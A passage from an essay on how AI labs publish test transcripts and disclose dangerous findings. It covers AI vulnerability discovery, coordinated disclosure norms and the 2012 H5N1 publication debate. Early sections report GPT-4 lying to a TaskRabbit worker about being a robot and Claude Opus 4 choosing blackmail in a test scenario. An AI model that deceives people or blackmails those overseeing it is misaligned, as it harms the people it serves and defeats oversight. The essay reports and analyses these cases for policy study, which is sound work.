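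Defenders of the research reply that nobody can define deception without referring to beliefs, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you think is false. Summerfield and colleagues themselves would reserve the word for cases where the deceiver privately keeps an accurate view of the facts. GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and then denied being one, so it arguably meets that condition, and "lie" seems a fair description. "Self-preservation" is harder to justify as an explanation of Claude's blackmail, because the testers had told the model to think about its goals and given it only one way to pursue them.

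The critique reached the general press within weeks. QOSHE's *Is AI really plotting against us?* (2025) reposts part of a Vox article that explained the critique clearly, under a headline as dramatic as the stories it questioned. ARC's six pages didn't get similar coverage, perhaps because a corrected record is less interesting to read about than a quarrel between researchers.

### How well people understand a model's reasoning

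Both episodes were memorable partly because the models seemed to explain themselves. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage readers to see a human-like mind. The paper includes no experiment, but others have tested how people read this kind of text.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from two models' reasoning about simple maths problems and had the models rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one. They then asked 80 people to choose, from four options, the sentence that had influenced the later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Even on questions where at least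 half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

This is a good reason to distrust confident readings of a model's reasoning, but the task was strange. In one question, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing it changed the model's next words but probably not its answer. Readers of the TaskRabbit excerpt want to know why GPT-4 lied, which is a different question and may be easier or harder to answer.

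In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them for judging the answers correctly. The paper describes reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, though its figures are more favourable to the traces than that description suggests.

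| What people saw with the answer | Judgements that were right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 65% | 52% |
| The full reasoning | 60.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

The last column follows from the paper's other figures. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers than those who saw nothing, and about as many wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, people who saw the summary did not reject more wrong answers than those who saw the full text, and people rejected the most wrong answers when they also saw a case against. A lab could do something similar by printing the best reason for doubt next to an excerpt. For the TaskRabbit story, that would have been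 the researcher's hint.

### How METR presents surprising results

The team that ran the TaskRabbit test became METR in December 2023. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, another result it expected people to misread. *Notes on Scientific Communication* (METR, 2025) explains how METR handled this.

METR considered building its main chart around the finding it thought was sturdier, that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. But this would have depended on METR being right about which finding mattered. Playing down the slowdown would also have been a little too convenient, because it was a real result that seemed to conflict with METR's earlier work showing rapid progress. METR chose to report exactly what it had measured and let readers interpret it, so it put the slowdown in the chart's title.

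METR put the study's main limits, including the programmers' experience and the size of their projects, in the chart's title and subtitle because it expected people to share the chart without the paper. It also writes its own short summaries, because otherwise someone who knew less about the study would write them.

METR had learned this from an earlier chart, which showed AI models completing longer and longer tasks. Many people thought the chart covered all kinds of work, but it covered software tasks that a program could score. Good captions don't solve the problem permanently, and METR was still answering misinterpretations of that work in January 2026. The slowdown figure also became outdated quickly. In February, METR (2026) reported that a follow-up experiment could not give a reliable figure, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. A result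 or an excerpt therefore needs a date and the name of the model, since people may still quote it long after the model is no longer in use.

### Whether misreading is a reason to withhold transcripts

These cases give some support to labs that want to withhold transcripts. ARC's full record did little to change the TaskRabbit story, and the June study led to both darker and more careful headlines. Few people follow a link to the evidence. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it.

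Withholding the transcripts did not prevent the misreadings. Reporters based the TaskRabbit stories on five bullet points and the first blackmail stories on a summary with no transcript. To avoid those headlines, the labs would have had to hide the findings, and the public would then learn about dangerous behaviour only when a lab thought it would sound harmless. Misreading can also make a model look safer than it is, as when Futurism blamed GPT-4's lie on its testers. Experts make mistakes too. Anthropic misread Mythos 5's reasoning in 2026 and corrected itself only after studying the whole run.

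The fear that readers will misread an excerpt is a better argument for publishing context at the same time, as close to the excerpt as possible, than for publishing less. "Given only two options, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs" is barely longer than the headlines that left out the options. Some editors would still cut the first four words, but a reporter who wanted to get the story right could do so on the first day, and anyone who later doubted the story could check the full transcript.

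Publishing more transcripts also means that more of them may end up in training data, and context for human readers doesn't reduce that risk. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes claimed to have malicious goals, and Anthropic thinks some of these claims came from published transcripts of research on deceptive models in its training data. Publication can also contaminate later tests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section on agentic misalignment tests, so the company kept using them after the blackmail scenario became public. If a later model scores better, it may have become safer, or its training data may have included the scenario about the executive and the affair.

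## Software flaws found by AI and the rules for disclosing them

A lab that wants to publish a hacking transcript with full context may have to wait, because the transcript may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Security researchers dealt with this problem long before AI models could find flaws. Many now practise coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker first and the public later, usually after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

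### How deadlines replaced secrecy

In the early 1990s, people who found a software flaw often reported it privately to the maker or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that helps organisations deal with security problems. Makers had no deadline for fixing flaws, and some did nothing. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws in full on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working exploits. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that users had a right to know the danger and that companies acted only under public pressure.

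CERT/CC (2000) used Bugtraq to announce a compromise. From October 9 of that year, it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Some critics thought this was still too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he accepted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

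CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for publishing flaws. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The deadline is no shorter because large organisations already struggle to meet it. The centre rejects indefinite secrecy because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often release the details themselves to force the maker to act. Before the deadline, it shares the information with trusted parties who can help with a fix, and sometimes with operators of critical infrastructure at risk.

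Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. It could previously publish as soon as a fix came out, but in 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* linked this change to more thorough fixes and wider installation. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that in 2021 the team added 30 days for users to install a fix. Under the current "90+30" rule, a maker that releases a fix on day 50 can expect the details to stay private until about day 80.

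In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws before anyone had fixed them. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes who received the report, which product the flaw affects, when the report went out and when the deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The early notice is meant for companies that build products from other companies' parts. For example, a chip maker may fix a driver, but users remain exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update. A phone maker that sees the notice knows to ask for the fix.

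Willis answered the question "Will this help attackers?" with a plain "No". That seems a little too confident now that attackers can cheaply have an AI model search a named component, though entries such as "Apple, Image Codecs" still leave a lot of code to search. The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025). One concern is that Google competes with some of the companies it names.

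The trial was still running on November 3, 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed 57 flaws with a recorded fix time. The median was 42 days, and only three took longer than 90. The typical time is probably somewhat longer, because these figures leave out more than 40 reports that makers were still working on. Six other flaws were overdue, including five in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. For 46 of the 57 fixed flaws, Project Zero didn't know when the fix had first reached a user's device.

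Other organisations set different terms. The security company VulnCheck sets a 120-day deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) and may give its customers the details earlier so that they can protect themselves. OpenAI keeps its first reports private and usually publishes only with the consent of the software's maker or maintainers, which puts much less pressure on a slow maker than a deadline does.

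### What a delay costs

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of a disclosure deadline. In the model, a planner acting for society decides how long a flaw stays secret, and the software's maker decides how to respond. The deadline matters partly because it changes how quickly the maker works.

A much simpler version shows the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program with a flaw. Attackers who know about the flaw break into 1% of the unprotected companies each day, starting with ten a day. While the flaw is secret, attackers have a 1 in 500 chance each day of finding it themselves. The maker needs at least 60 days to write a fix and uses any extra time it is given. Once the fix is out, half of the remaining companies install it every ten days.

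| When the details and the fix come out | Expected break-ins | Expected break-ins if attackers are ten times as likely to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Details at once, fix on day 60 | 745 | 745 |
| Details on day 45, fix on day 60 | 315 | 450 |
| Both on day 60 | 180 | 395 |
| Both on day 90 | 220 | 625 |
| Fix on day 90, details on day 120 | 115 | 610 |

Immediate publication is the worst choice because attackers get two months before anyone can install a fix. A deadline that the maker cannot meet also leads to many break-ins. With publication on day 45, about 150 of the 315 break-ins happen in the 15 days before the fix arrives. Project Zero's approach of waiting another 30 days after the fix, by which time seven in eight companies have installed it, gives the best result in the first column.

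The case for a deadline depends on the maker working more slowly without one. If the maker always finished the fix on day 60, longer secrecy would reduce break-ins in this model, because publication would only inform more attackers. The model also leaves out companies that could switch off the program or block the attack once they knew about the flaw. Including them would make early publication less harmful.

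There is good evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied flaws handled by CERT/CC and found that disclosure made a software vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Disclosure can also increase attacks. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, which shows how much harm secrecy can do. But after disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study covered only 18 flaws, all of which attackers had already found useful, so ordinary flaws probably attract far less interest. It also measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, not of publishing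 a working exploit.

More recent figures suggest that attackers ignore most disclosed flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found known attacks on only two. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true number could be higher.

AI changes the calculation by making flaws easier to find. In the second column of the table, attackers are ten times as likely to find the flaw each day. Waiting until day 90 instead of day 60 now leads to 230 extra break-ins, compared with 40 before. The extra 30 days after the fix prevent only about 15 break-ins, because attackers have probably found the flaw already. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown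 flaws with little effort.

### What Anthropic revealed about Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes what the model did in Anthropic's tests. It could discuss few of the flaws in detail because more than 99% were still unfixed.

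They gave more detail about flaws that had been fixed, because a fix existed. They explained two of these, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in the related system FreeBSD. They also explained how the model's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker complete control of a server. But they did not name the virtual machine software in which the model found another flaw, and they described the web browser exploits only in general terms.

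The exploits that Carlini and colleagues could describe were among the model's simplest. To demonstrate its skill safely, they had it attack Linux flaws that developers had fixed more than a year earlier, and then explained two of the exploits at length. This approach is useful for a lab that can't publish a transcript of its most impressive result, though the model may remember an old flaw from its training data. Carlini and colleagues thought memory was unlikely to explain the results because the model had written equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws, but readers could not see those.

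They also reported roughly how much searching a success took. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000 and produced the famous flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so someone who saw only that run's transcript would greatly underestimate the cost of finding the flaw.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but not how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Schneier and Lie wanted overall performance figures and independent audits, and did not ask for the withheld exploits. Neither request would require Anthropic to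 reveal an unrepaired flaw.

### How a cryptographic fingerprint works

Anthropic offered a way to check some of its claims later. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes, or cryptographic fingerprints, of documents describing flaws and exploits they could not yet reveal. They promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic has since extended the method to a public ledger with thousands of entries, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check one.

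1. Anthropic writes down the details of a flaw in a fixed format, including the affected code, the severity and the steps that reproduce the problem.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public mathematical function that turns any file into a string of 128 letters and digits. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the document private. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the document.
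4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document.
5. A reader runs the document through the same function. If the result matches the earlier string, the document is the one Anthropic had when it published the string.

The method is secure only if nobody can guess the document's exact text. If a document contained only a product name and the word "critical", an attacker could hash every likely combination and look for a match. Anthropic's documents include long technical descriptions, which nobody could guess word for word.

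A matching fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real, or that an AI model found it without help. As Carlini and colleagues wrote in a footnote, a fingerprint also reveals nothing about what a file contains until someone opens it, and the file could be empty. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the fingerprint. An outsider can rely only on the date when the fingerprint became public, preferably from an independent copy of the page.

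The ledger is more informative than a few isolated fingerprints because Anthropic never removes an entry, even after marking the finding as withdrawn or duplicate. If it could delete its mistakes, it could publish thousands of fingerprints and later reveal only the impressive findings. However, when Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn or duplicate before revealing it, readers can count the failure but can't learn from it, because they see only the fingerprint and a date.

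Labs could use the same method for test transcripts, including the ones Anthropic withheld after its models attacked real systems. A fingerprint published soon after a run would let readers check whether anyone had edited the transcript before its release. It would be less helpful for a redacted transcript, because removing even one name changes the fingerprint. A lab could instead fingerprint each step separately and later publish only the safe steps. It would need to add a long random string to each step first, because an attacker could otherwise guess a short command and check the guess against the fingerprint.

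### The count in November

By November 2, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Maintainers of open-source projects, who are often unpaid, had received 5,087 reports.

The ledger held 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, worked out from it:

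| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity called the number of fixes "a staggering failure". But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have repaired, of which the ledger marks only 217 as fixed. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft make to their own products. Anthropic said in its first progress report that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

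Even by the higher figure, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. A lab that waited for a fix before releasing each transcript would therefore still be withholding most of its transcripts after seven months.

Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Garrity therefore also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited. Better evidence that others were finding them comes from 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Garrity (2026) identified these in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger listed 202 fixes. Someone else had probably found at least some of the 18, though a maintainer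 can also remove a flaw by accident while changing the code for another reason.

The published entries let Garrity test one of Anthropic's claims from April. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The contractors who agreed with Claude so often in April had judged a different set of flaws, and may have paid less attention to how people use the software. Maintainers may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own code. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the difference from the April summary.

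The 94.2% confirmation rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also applies only to the sixth of the findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic gives priority to those it considers most severe. The results for curl, a widely used download tool, were much less favourable. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had examined by November, 19 did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones, and nine were awaiting a decision. One project can't establish the overall rate, but the result shows why outsiders want to see the findings as well as the percentage.

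### Which parts of a transcript help attackers

A transcript of a successful hacking run can reveal where a flaw is, how to exploit it and how the agent searched for it. The danger of revealing each detail depends on whether a fix exists and which AI models an attacker can use.

Before a flaw is fixed, knowing its location may be enough to exploit it. CyberGym, an academic test, gives an agent a short description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, then asks it to produce an input that triggers the flaw. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that anyone could use, on 66.6%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best scores were under 20% in early 2025. A vague hint that would once have helped only an expert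 can now be enough for many people to exploit a flaw.

Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle used smaller, cheaper, publicly available models to reproduce many of the examples of software flaws Anthropic had described. Aisle had shown the models the relevant section of code, which is a very large hint. The result shows how much a transcript could reveal by naming the right file, but not that small models could have found the flaws in a whole operating system.

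Triggering a flaw is still easier than using it to take over a computer. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and asked each model to write working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's usual protections, so neither figure measures how easily the models could attack an ordinary user. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) says that this ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried Anthropic most. Epoch AI also found a major advance in exploit development. A finished exploit would therefore help someone with a weaker model far more than the location of the flaw would.

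Once a fix for open-source software comes out, the flaw is easy to locate because anyone can compare the old and new code. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. For the exploits they described in detail, it started with only the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the fix. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An attacker with a model this capable would save little time by reading a transcript of the exploit, but an attacker without one could save weeks.

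The search method stays useful to attackers the longest, because they can apply it to other software after developers have fixed the original flaw. Carlini and colleagues published an outline of theirs. They asked the model to look for a flaw, assigned separate copies to different files and had another copy check the results. Publishing this was reasonable, since the instructions were so simple that most of the skill clearly came from the model. The decision would be harder for a lab whose results depended on an elaborate system of prompts and tools, because that system could make a weaker model much more dangerous.

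It therefore makes sense to withhold almost all of a hacking transcript until a fix is available. Redaction is unlikely to work before then, because file names, error messages and code fragments appear throughout the transcript, and any of them could reveal where the flaw is. After users have had time to install the fix, a lab could remove the finished exploit and publish the rest. Readers could still see how the agent found the flaw, how often it made mistakes and whether a person helped.

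### Whether 90 days is too long or too short

AI gives researchers a reason to shorten the usual deadline. If other people can find a flaw with the same tools, secrecy protects users for less time. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Aisle had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers can also use AI to turn a new fix into an exploit within hours or days, so the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation may offer less protection than they used to. In the table above, if attackers understood every fix on the day it came out, waiting until day 120 would be no better than publishing the details on day 90.

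Some maintainers, by contrast, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, so 90 days would be plenty for one report but may be far too little for a volunteer who receives 40 at once. Tech Brew predicted in May that the 90-day clock would start "a lot more often".

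Much of the delay comes before the 90-day disclosure period, which begins when a maintainer receives a report. Anthropic has to check its findings before reporting them, and it describes human review as the main bottleneck. In June, Garrity calculated that the company would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace at the time. Many of those findings would turn out to be false or trivial, and Anthropic has since sped up. But an attacker can discover a flaw while it awaits review, and changing the deadline would not prevent that.

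Anthropic has tried to move faster by letting maintainers request unreviewed reports. By October it had sent out nearly 5,000 of them, which shifted much of the checking to maintainers who were already overloaded, though they had at least agreed to the work by asking for the reports. Curl, by contrast, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since October 26, according to Cornelißen. Its maintainers apparently no longer consider secrecy worth the effort for these flaws.

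A single deadline for every flaw therefore makes less sense than it did. Severe flaws that AI can easily rediscover need a short deadline and immediate attention, while minor ones may not need secrecy at all. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* already allows some flexibility, but Garrity found it confusing. In one passage, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a fix comes out, whichever is sooner. In another, it says it will generally wait 45 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details. The two could be compatible if the first means a brief notice. Even so, ten findings were already past the 90-day limit in June without any public details, which weakens the pressure the deadline is meant to create.

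### Dangerous abilities that have no patch

Coordinated disclosure works because someone can usually repair the flaw, and the deadline gives the software's maker a reason to hurry. A model's ability to help someone grow a pathogen can't be repaired in the same way. The lab can add safeguards, but the model may still have the ability. If the lab has released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it can't force people to replace their copies with a safer version. A laboratory method in a transcript would also work for a reader who had no access to the model.

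Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, that treats security vulnerabilities separately from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. The category includes conventional software flaws and a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a "universal jailbreak" (a prompt that gets past the safeguards on almost any subject).

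For these problems, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is genuinely trying to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness, which makes sense because the same jailbreak often works on several models.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, which include deception, manipulation, flattery of users and harm to their mental health. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, if nobody knows how to stop a model from flattering its users, keeping it secret for 60 days would achieve little. Publishing the flaw immediately could help people choose a better product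 and would give attackers almost nothing.

A dangerous biological ability fits neither category well, because it could cause severe harm, as a security vulnerability could, but may have no specific fix. Transluce makes an exception for information hazards. It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody could feasibly patch. It may also give the developer more detail than the public. The exception has no deadline, which is sensible for the instructions themselves but leaves Transluce to decide how much of the surrounding evidence to publish.

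The policy also lets Transluce withhold some of the prompts that exposed a weakness, so that it can later test whether the developer has fixed the problem or only blocked the published examples. Transluce may also sign a confidentiality agreement in exchange for deeper access to a model, and that agreement can override the normal rules.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 is that evaluators publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Readers can then see an evaluator's rules before a dispute arises and complain if the evaluator breaks them. But two evaluators could meet the requirement with very different deadlines, so readers would still need to compare their policies.

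Project Zero's early notices could suit dangerous abilities better than its deadlines do. Soon after a test, a lab could announce which model showed the ability, what kind of test revealed it and whether the safeguards stopped it, along with a fingerprint of the transcript. Vetted specialists could read the transcript and later confirm that it matched the fingerprint. The announcement would give governments and other labs time to prepare without waiting for a fix, which might never come.

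## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Long before AI labs did, biologists had to decide how to publish research about a danger that had no fix. In 2011, two research groups altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu might spread among people. Both groups wanted to publish in full. A US advisory board asked them to leave out the details, then changed its mind about four months later.

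H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Most had caught it from birds, and it did not pass easily from person to person. Until the experiments, nobody knew whether it could ever spread efficiently between mammals. The results suggested that a pandemic strain might arise in nature, but the manuscripts might also help someone make one.

### From redaction to full publication

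Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his group's result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, reached a similar result with a different experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

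The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to read both manuscripts. The board had reviewed papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus in 2005 and supported open publication. This time it advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without "the methodological and other details that could enable replication", according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), released on December 20. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions.

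The board could not enforce this advice because it had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals agreed to consider redaction, but only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full details. NIH said the government was working on a secure way to provide them.

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause eventually lasted a year. It applied only to research, but the journals also held back the papers.

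The board's members explained their unanimous advice in an article on January 31. They acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before, and compared their position to that of physicists during the nuclear weapons research of the 1940s. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article along with the other official statements.

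The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16–17. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction would not work for these two papers. The group favoured full publication after a delay, during which officials would explain the research to the public and review its safety. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports two dissenters on full publication: Paul Keim, the board's chair, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that had funded the studies. Both agreed, though, that nobody could set up a redaction system quickly.

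The group was not neutral, since it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that WHO also had an interest in protecting a fragile agreement under which countries shared virus samples.

The board met again on March 29–30 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NIH and the US health secretary accepted both recommendations on April 20. Both papers came out in full that year, though Fouchier first had to settle a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

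### Why the board changed its mind and still disagreed

In March, the board learned from one author that the altered virus had killed only ferrets that researchers infected directly, not those that caught it through the air. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. It added that any information showing how to do this should stay out of Fouchier's paper.

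The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain, and that the paper could enable misuse in the near term. All 18 voters had the full text and could question the researchers, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of access. In November, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) conceded that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

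An AI lab makes the same kind of judgment when it withholds a transcript because its experts consider it too dangerous, but it usually doesn't tell readers whether the experts agreed. Publishing the board's 12–6 vote showed the public that the case was close and revealed nothing about the virus.

Some of the evidence behind the reversal remained secret. The board heard unpublished data on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving, and national security officials gave it a classified briefing. Outsiders could read the arguments on both sides but could not tell how much the secret evidence had influenced the vote.

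The majority also considered that some governments might cooperate less on flu monitoring, which depends on shared samples and data, if the United States appeared to be keeping useful health information to itself. This was a reason to publish even if the details were somewhat dangerous.

### Why redaction failed

No system existed for carrying out the board's first recommendation. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified for the details, send the details securely and make sure the laboratories kept them secret. The laboratories were in many countries, including some where H5N1 was circulating. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the information. One study came from the Netherlands, and one of the journals was international, so a US agency could not simply take charge. When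 the board asked about progress in March, officials were still looking for a workable system.

The law was another obstacle. WHO's report cited complex national and international legislation as a cause, and the board described many of the difficulties as legal, though neither named particular laws. US export rules probably caused some of the trouble. They generally exempt results that researchers intend to publish, so sending a foreign scientist details deliberately kept out of a paper could require a licence.

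Under US freedom-of-information law, federal agencies must release records to anyone who requests them unless a specific exemption applies. An agency that held the unclassified details in order to distribute them might have struggled to refuse such a request. Classifying the details would have let the agency refuse, but would also have kept them from most of the foreign health officials who needed them.

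Some participants in the WHO meeting also thought redaction would achieve little, because the researchers had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This argument is good if the likely attackers are experts but weaker if they are not, because a gap that a virologist could fill might stop someone with less training. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) make this distinction in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They see less harm in sharing easily discovered information when the threat comes from a few sophisticated groups, because those groups probably know it already. But even information that an expert could easily rediscover may be worth withholding, in their view, if the threat comes from many unskilled people.

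The board also intervened very late, after Fouchier had already described the result at a conference, and its request for redaction made the result famous. *The New York Times* warned of "an engineered doomsday" in an editorial quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Lewis and colleagues point out that a loud public argument over hazardous information can show attackers which approaches experts fear most. A lab that announces an alarming test result but withholds the transcript runs a similar risk, though the alternative is to withhold the result as well.

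### Whether the details helped flu surveillance

Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories could look for the same genetic changes in viruses from birds, other animals and people. If laboratories found these changes, health officials would know which strains to watch and could choose better vaccines to stockpile. Most of the board accepted this argument in March, partly because of the new data on how the virus was evolving.

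The minority doubted that the benefit would come soon. A virus in the wild might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, and searching for the published changes could distract laboratories from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance collected and analysed samples too slowly to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread, even if laboratories knew what to look for.

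Redacted versions of the papers would still have reported that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which was enough to justify more spending on vaccines or monitoring. The case for publishing the details therefore depends mostly on their use in surveillance and on letting other scientists check the work.

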